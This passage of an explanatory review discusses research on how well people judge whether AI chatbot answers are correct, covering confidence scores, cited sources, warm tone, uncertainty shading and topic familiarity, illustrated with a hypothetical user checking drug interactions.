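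On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a right answer would get a higher rating than a wrong one in about 55% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Yet in a separate survey of 1,000 users by the same researchers, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of AI answers.

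The confidence levels in the experiment were also random, so they carried no information about whether an answer was right. Among people who saw one, a high level raised the average rating from 3.62 to 3.77, and so did a right answer. The two effects added up, so if every right answer had come with high confidence and every wrong one with low confidence, right answers would have averaged about 0.3 points higher and outscored wrong ones in about 59% of pairs.

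People may respond weakly to these displays partly because they don't know what "confidence" means. In interviews with eight young users, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and some as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. She would be less likely to check an answer marked "85% confident" than someone who took that to mean a 15% chance of error.

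When participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust changed greatly and the displays no longer affected it. Nadia rarely gets such feedback about drug interactions, so a misleading confidence figure could influence her on that topic for a long time.

A developer could instead state the system's overall accuracy. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that understanding such a figure better didn't necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately. Nadia could also infer little about the system's accuracy on drugs from its overall accuracy.

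### Links and sources

Users seem to prefer evidence to confidence figures. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, the most common ways of checking an answer included searching online and reviewing the AI's sources, while asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common. One interviewee said that a link makes it seem as if the AI "actually went in and did research".

A link is weak evidence for an answer if the user doesn't open it. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that models make up references much more often in some fields than in others, so two citations that look equally respectable can deserve very different amounts of trust.

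Reading the source is much better for judging an answer. Warren and colleagues report an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked the sources got better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though they still accepted some wrong ones. But people often don't click the links. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment in which the chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants opened.

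Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, made the evidence easier to reach. Their chatbot analyzes records of how people use a website. In one example, it reports that 31.3% of an online shop's mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their carts. Users can see where this figure comes from without reading any code. When they point at it, a panel shows that 67.3% of these visitors put something in a cart and 36% reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3 percentage points.

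Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each, comparing these citations with program code and with no explanation. In the first, every claim was correct, and people rated the claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the second, some claims were wrong, and people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with citations than with code or no explanation. Together, the results seem to show that citations help people tell correct claims from wrong ones. The evidence would be more convincing if one experiment had found both effects, since the two tested different uses of the tool.

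The task also suits the method, because almost anyone can subtract 36 from 67.3. For Nadia, the closest equivalent would be a quotation from a drug-interactions database that names both medicines, which she could check without knowing any pharmacology.

### Warmth, and the decision to check

Users may rely more on a model that sounds friendly, though a friendly tone doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. In the abstract of the published version of *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) say that greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" lead people to see a model as more competent and "in turn, rely 30% more" on it. In the 2024 version, they report a much smaller direct effect, an average increase in reliance of 1.7%. The 30% in that version was the difference in reliance between users who saw the greeting agent as more competent and those who saw it as less competent, and the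 two groups may have differed in other ways.

Yazan and colleagues tested how a chatbot's warm tone affected 199 people, who answered six hard multiple-choice questions with its help. The chatbot was right on three and wrong on three. For some people, it began "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The others got the same information in a neutral tone. The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer, so a person with an even chance of agreeing under the neutral tone would agree about 67% of the time under the warm one.

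Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads people to rely on wrong answers. Warmth did multiply the odds of agreeing with wrong answers by 2.1, but it multiplied the odds of agreeing with right answers by almost as much (1.9). The result for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance, and the effect over all answers wasn't significant either. If warmth does anything, it probably makes people agree more in general, much as longer explanations did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

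Participants could check the answers, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 opened them for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots less checked more. Someone who checks everything or nothing is acting on a general opinion of chatbots rather than on evidence about the particular answer.

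People who checked answers with other AI tools tended to be more accurate, but those who opened more web pages did not. The web pages may not have helped because the researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict or are easy to misread.

### Doubt about the whole answer or its parts

An answer can contain ten statements, only one of which is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing a model's uncertainty. The first gave one uncertainty score for the whole answer. The second split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The third shaded individual words, with darker shading for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability.

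In the study, 192 people without medical jobs answered eight hard medical questions. They saw answers from GPT-4o mini, an older model that got four of the questions right, and could follow its links or search the web. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty display. The last column of the table gives their sensitivity, or how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Sensitivity |
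|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 |

The study found no significant difference between the displays in how much people's agreement depended on whether the AI was right, so the differences it observed may be due to chance. Shading words significantly raised overall agreement, from 67.4% to 73.0%, but it did so for right and wrong answers alike. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate.

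Word shading can also mislead users, because it reflects the probability of each word rather than of the claim. A model can split its probability between "safe" and "fine" while strongly favoring the answer that two medicines are safe together, and it can assign high probability to every word in a false sentence.

People who saw a score for each step followed fewer links than people who saw no display (0.32 per question, compared with 0.56) and made fewer web searches (0.25, compared with 0.34). Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that the step scores discouraged people from checking for themselves. But people who saw these scores searched about twice as often when the answer was wrong (0.34 searches per question) as when it was right (0.16). Without a display, searching didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. So the step scores may have helped people focus their checking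 on the answers that needed it, although their final answers were no more accurate.

### What the user already knows

A user's own knowledge should be one of the best cues, but feeling familiar with a topic isn't the same as knowing about it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who felt more familiar with a topic agreed more with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. Someone who vaguely remembers that mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal could easily find that answer convincing.

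Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that self-rated knowledge made little difference to how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Neither study tested real experts, and a pharmacist would surely do better than Nadia on drug interactions.

Knowing about chatbots may help users more than feeling familiar with the topic. Yazan and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on AI and chatbots. When the chatbot was wrong, people who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the right answer. When it was right, their scores made no significant difference. This pattern is desirable, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign knowledge of chatbots, and the benefit across all questions wasn't significant.

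*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people also judge the model itself, by whether it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. This is sensible if their confidence is well founded, but it tests the model only on subjects they know. Nadia would find that her model agrees with her about common subjects, and might then carry that good impression over to drugs, as participants in Biswas and colleagues' study did from one task to another.

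### Cases unlike the training data

An experiment from before chatbots became popular suggests that people may rely on a model more where it is weak, when ideally they would rely on it less. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how people rely on a model when the cases differ from its training data. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that people surprisingly relied on the model more in these cases, although it performed worse. Perhaps the strange cases also made people less sure of their own judgment. Nadia is in that position with rare drug interactions, since she has no opinion of her own and the model probably had little training data on them.

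Later studies don't settle whether this holds for chatbots. Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed with the chatbot less on topics they felt they knew less about, which suggests the opposite. But a topic that is unfamiliar to a user can still be well covered in a model's training data.

Another 2021 study, *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, gave users a score to warn them when a case was unlike the training data. The software detected such cases well in images, sound and motion data, and people trusted predictions less when the score was low. Such a warning would directly address Nadia's problem if developers could produce one for questions in words. The study measured people's reported trust and willingness to act, so it is only indirect evidence that they would catch more errors.

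People have opinions about where AI is weak. Participants in the study by Warren and colleagues rated medical answers (3.60) as slightly less accurate than answers about gardening (3.73) or mathematics (3.75). In the study by Yazan and colleagues, the best predictor of disagreement was a belief that the question was hard for the chatbot. That belief made people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and less accurate when it was right.

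However, neither experiment could show whether such opinions are good evidence. The researchers made the AI right about half the time on every topic or question, so nobody could do better by knowing where it was weak. This design helps isolate the effect of tone or a label, but it removes the connection between topic and accuracy that makes Nadia's case difficult. Distrusting every answer about medicines would seem unreasonably suspicious in these experiments, but Nadia would be right to do it with her own model.

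### Topic, model or neither

The cues differ in what they can be evidence about.

| Cue | What it can be evidence about | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Greetings and warmth | Neither the topic nor the model | Somewhat more agreement, with right and wrong answers |
| Stated overall accuracy | The model in general | No clear improvement in reliance |
| Agreement with the user's confident opinions | The model, on topics the user knows | Shapes reliance on the model |
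| Confident wording and confidence scores | The answer, if the model's confidence is informative on that topic | A large effect when the answer is hidden, a small one when it is visible |
| Unopened links | Very little | Can make answers seem more credible |
| Sources or working that the user reads | The answer | Better discrimination |
| Similarity to the training data | The topic | Less trust in unfamiliar cases |

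Confidence scores are the hardest to classify. A score that fell whenever the model answered questions on a weak topic would be evidence about the topic. But a model's confidence can be informative in some subjects and useless in others, as Cacioli found with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a user needs to know something about the topic before she can tell how informative a score is.

Most of the interventions changed how much people relied on the AI without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Word shading did this, and so did the separate verdicts and explanations that Mishra and colleagues showed to car buyers. Either addition alone produced a smaller gain in accuracy, from 61.8% to 63.1% with the separate verdicts and to 63.9% with the explanations. Warren and colleagues mention a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer had the opposite effect, with people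 accepting fewer wrong answers but also rejecting more right ones.

The best evidence that users can be helped to tell right answers from wrong ones is for sources they actually read and for the citations studied by Law and colleagues, both of which users can check for themselves. In a simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's internal confidence also helped.

On a topic like rare drug interactions, Nadia would get much stronger evidence from the five-question test suggested earlier, with a pharmacist marking the answers, than from most of these cues.
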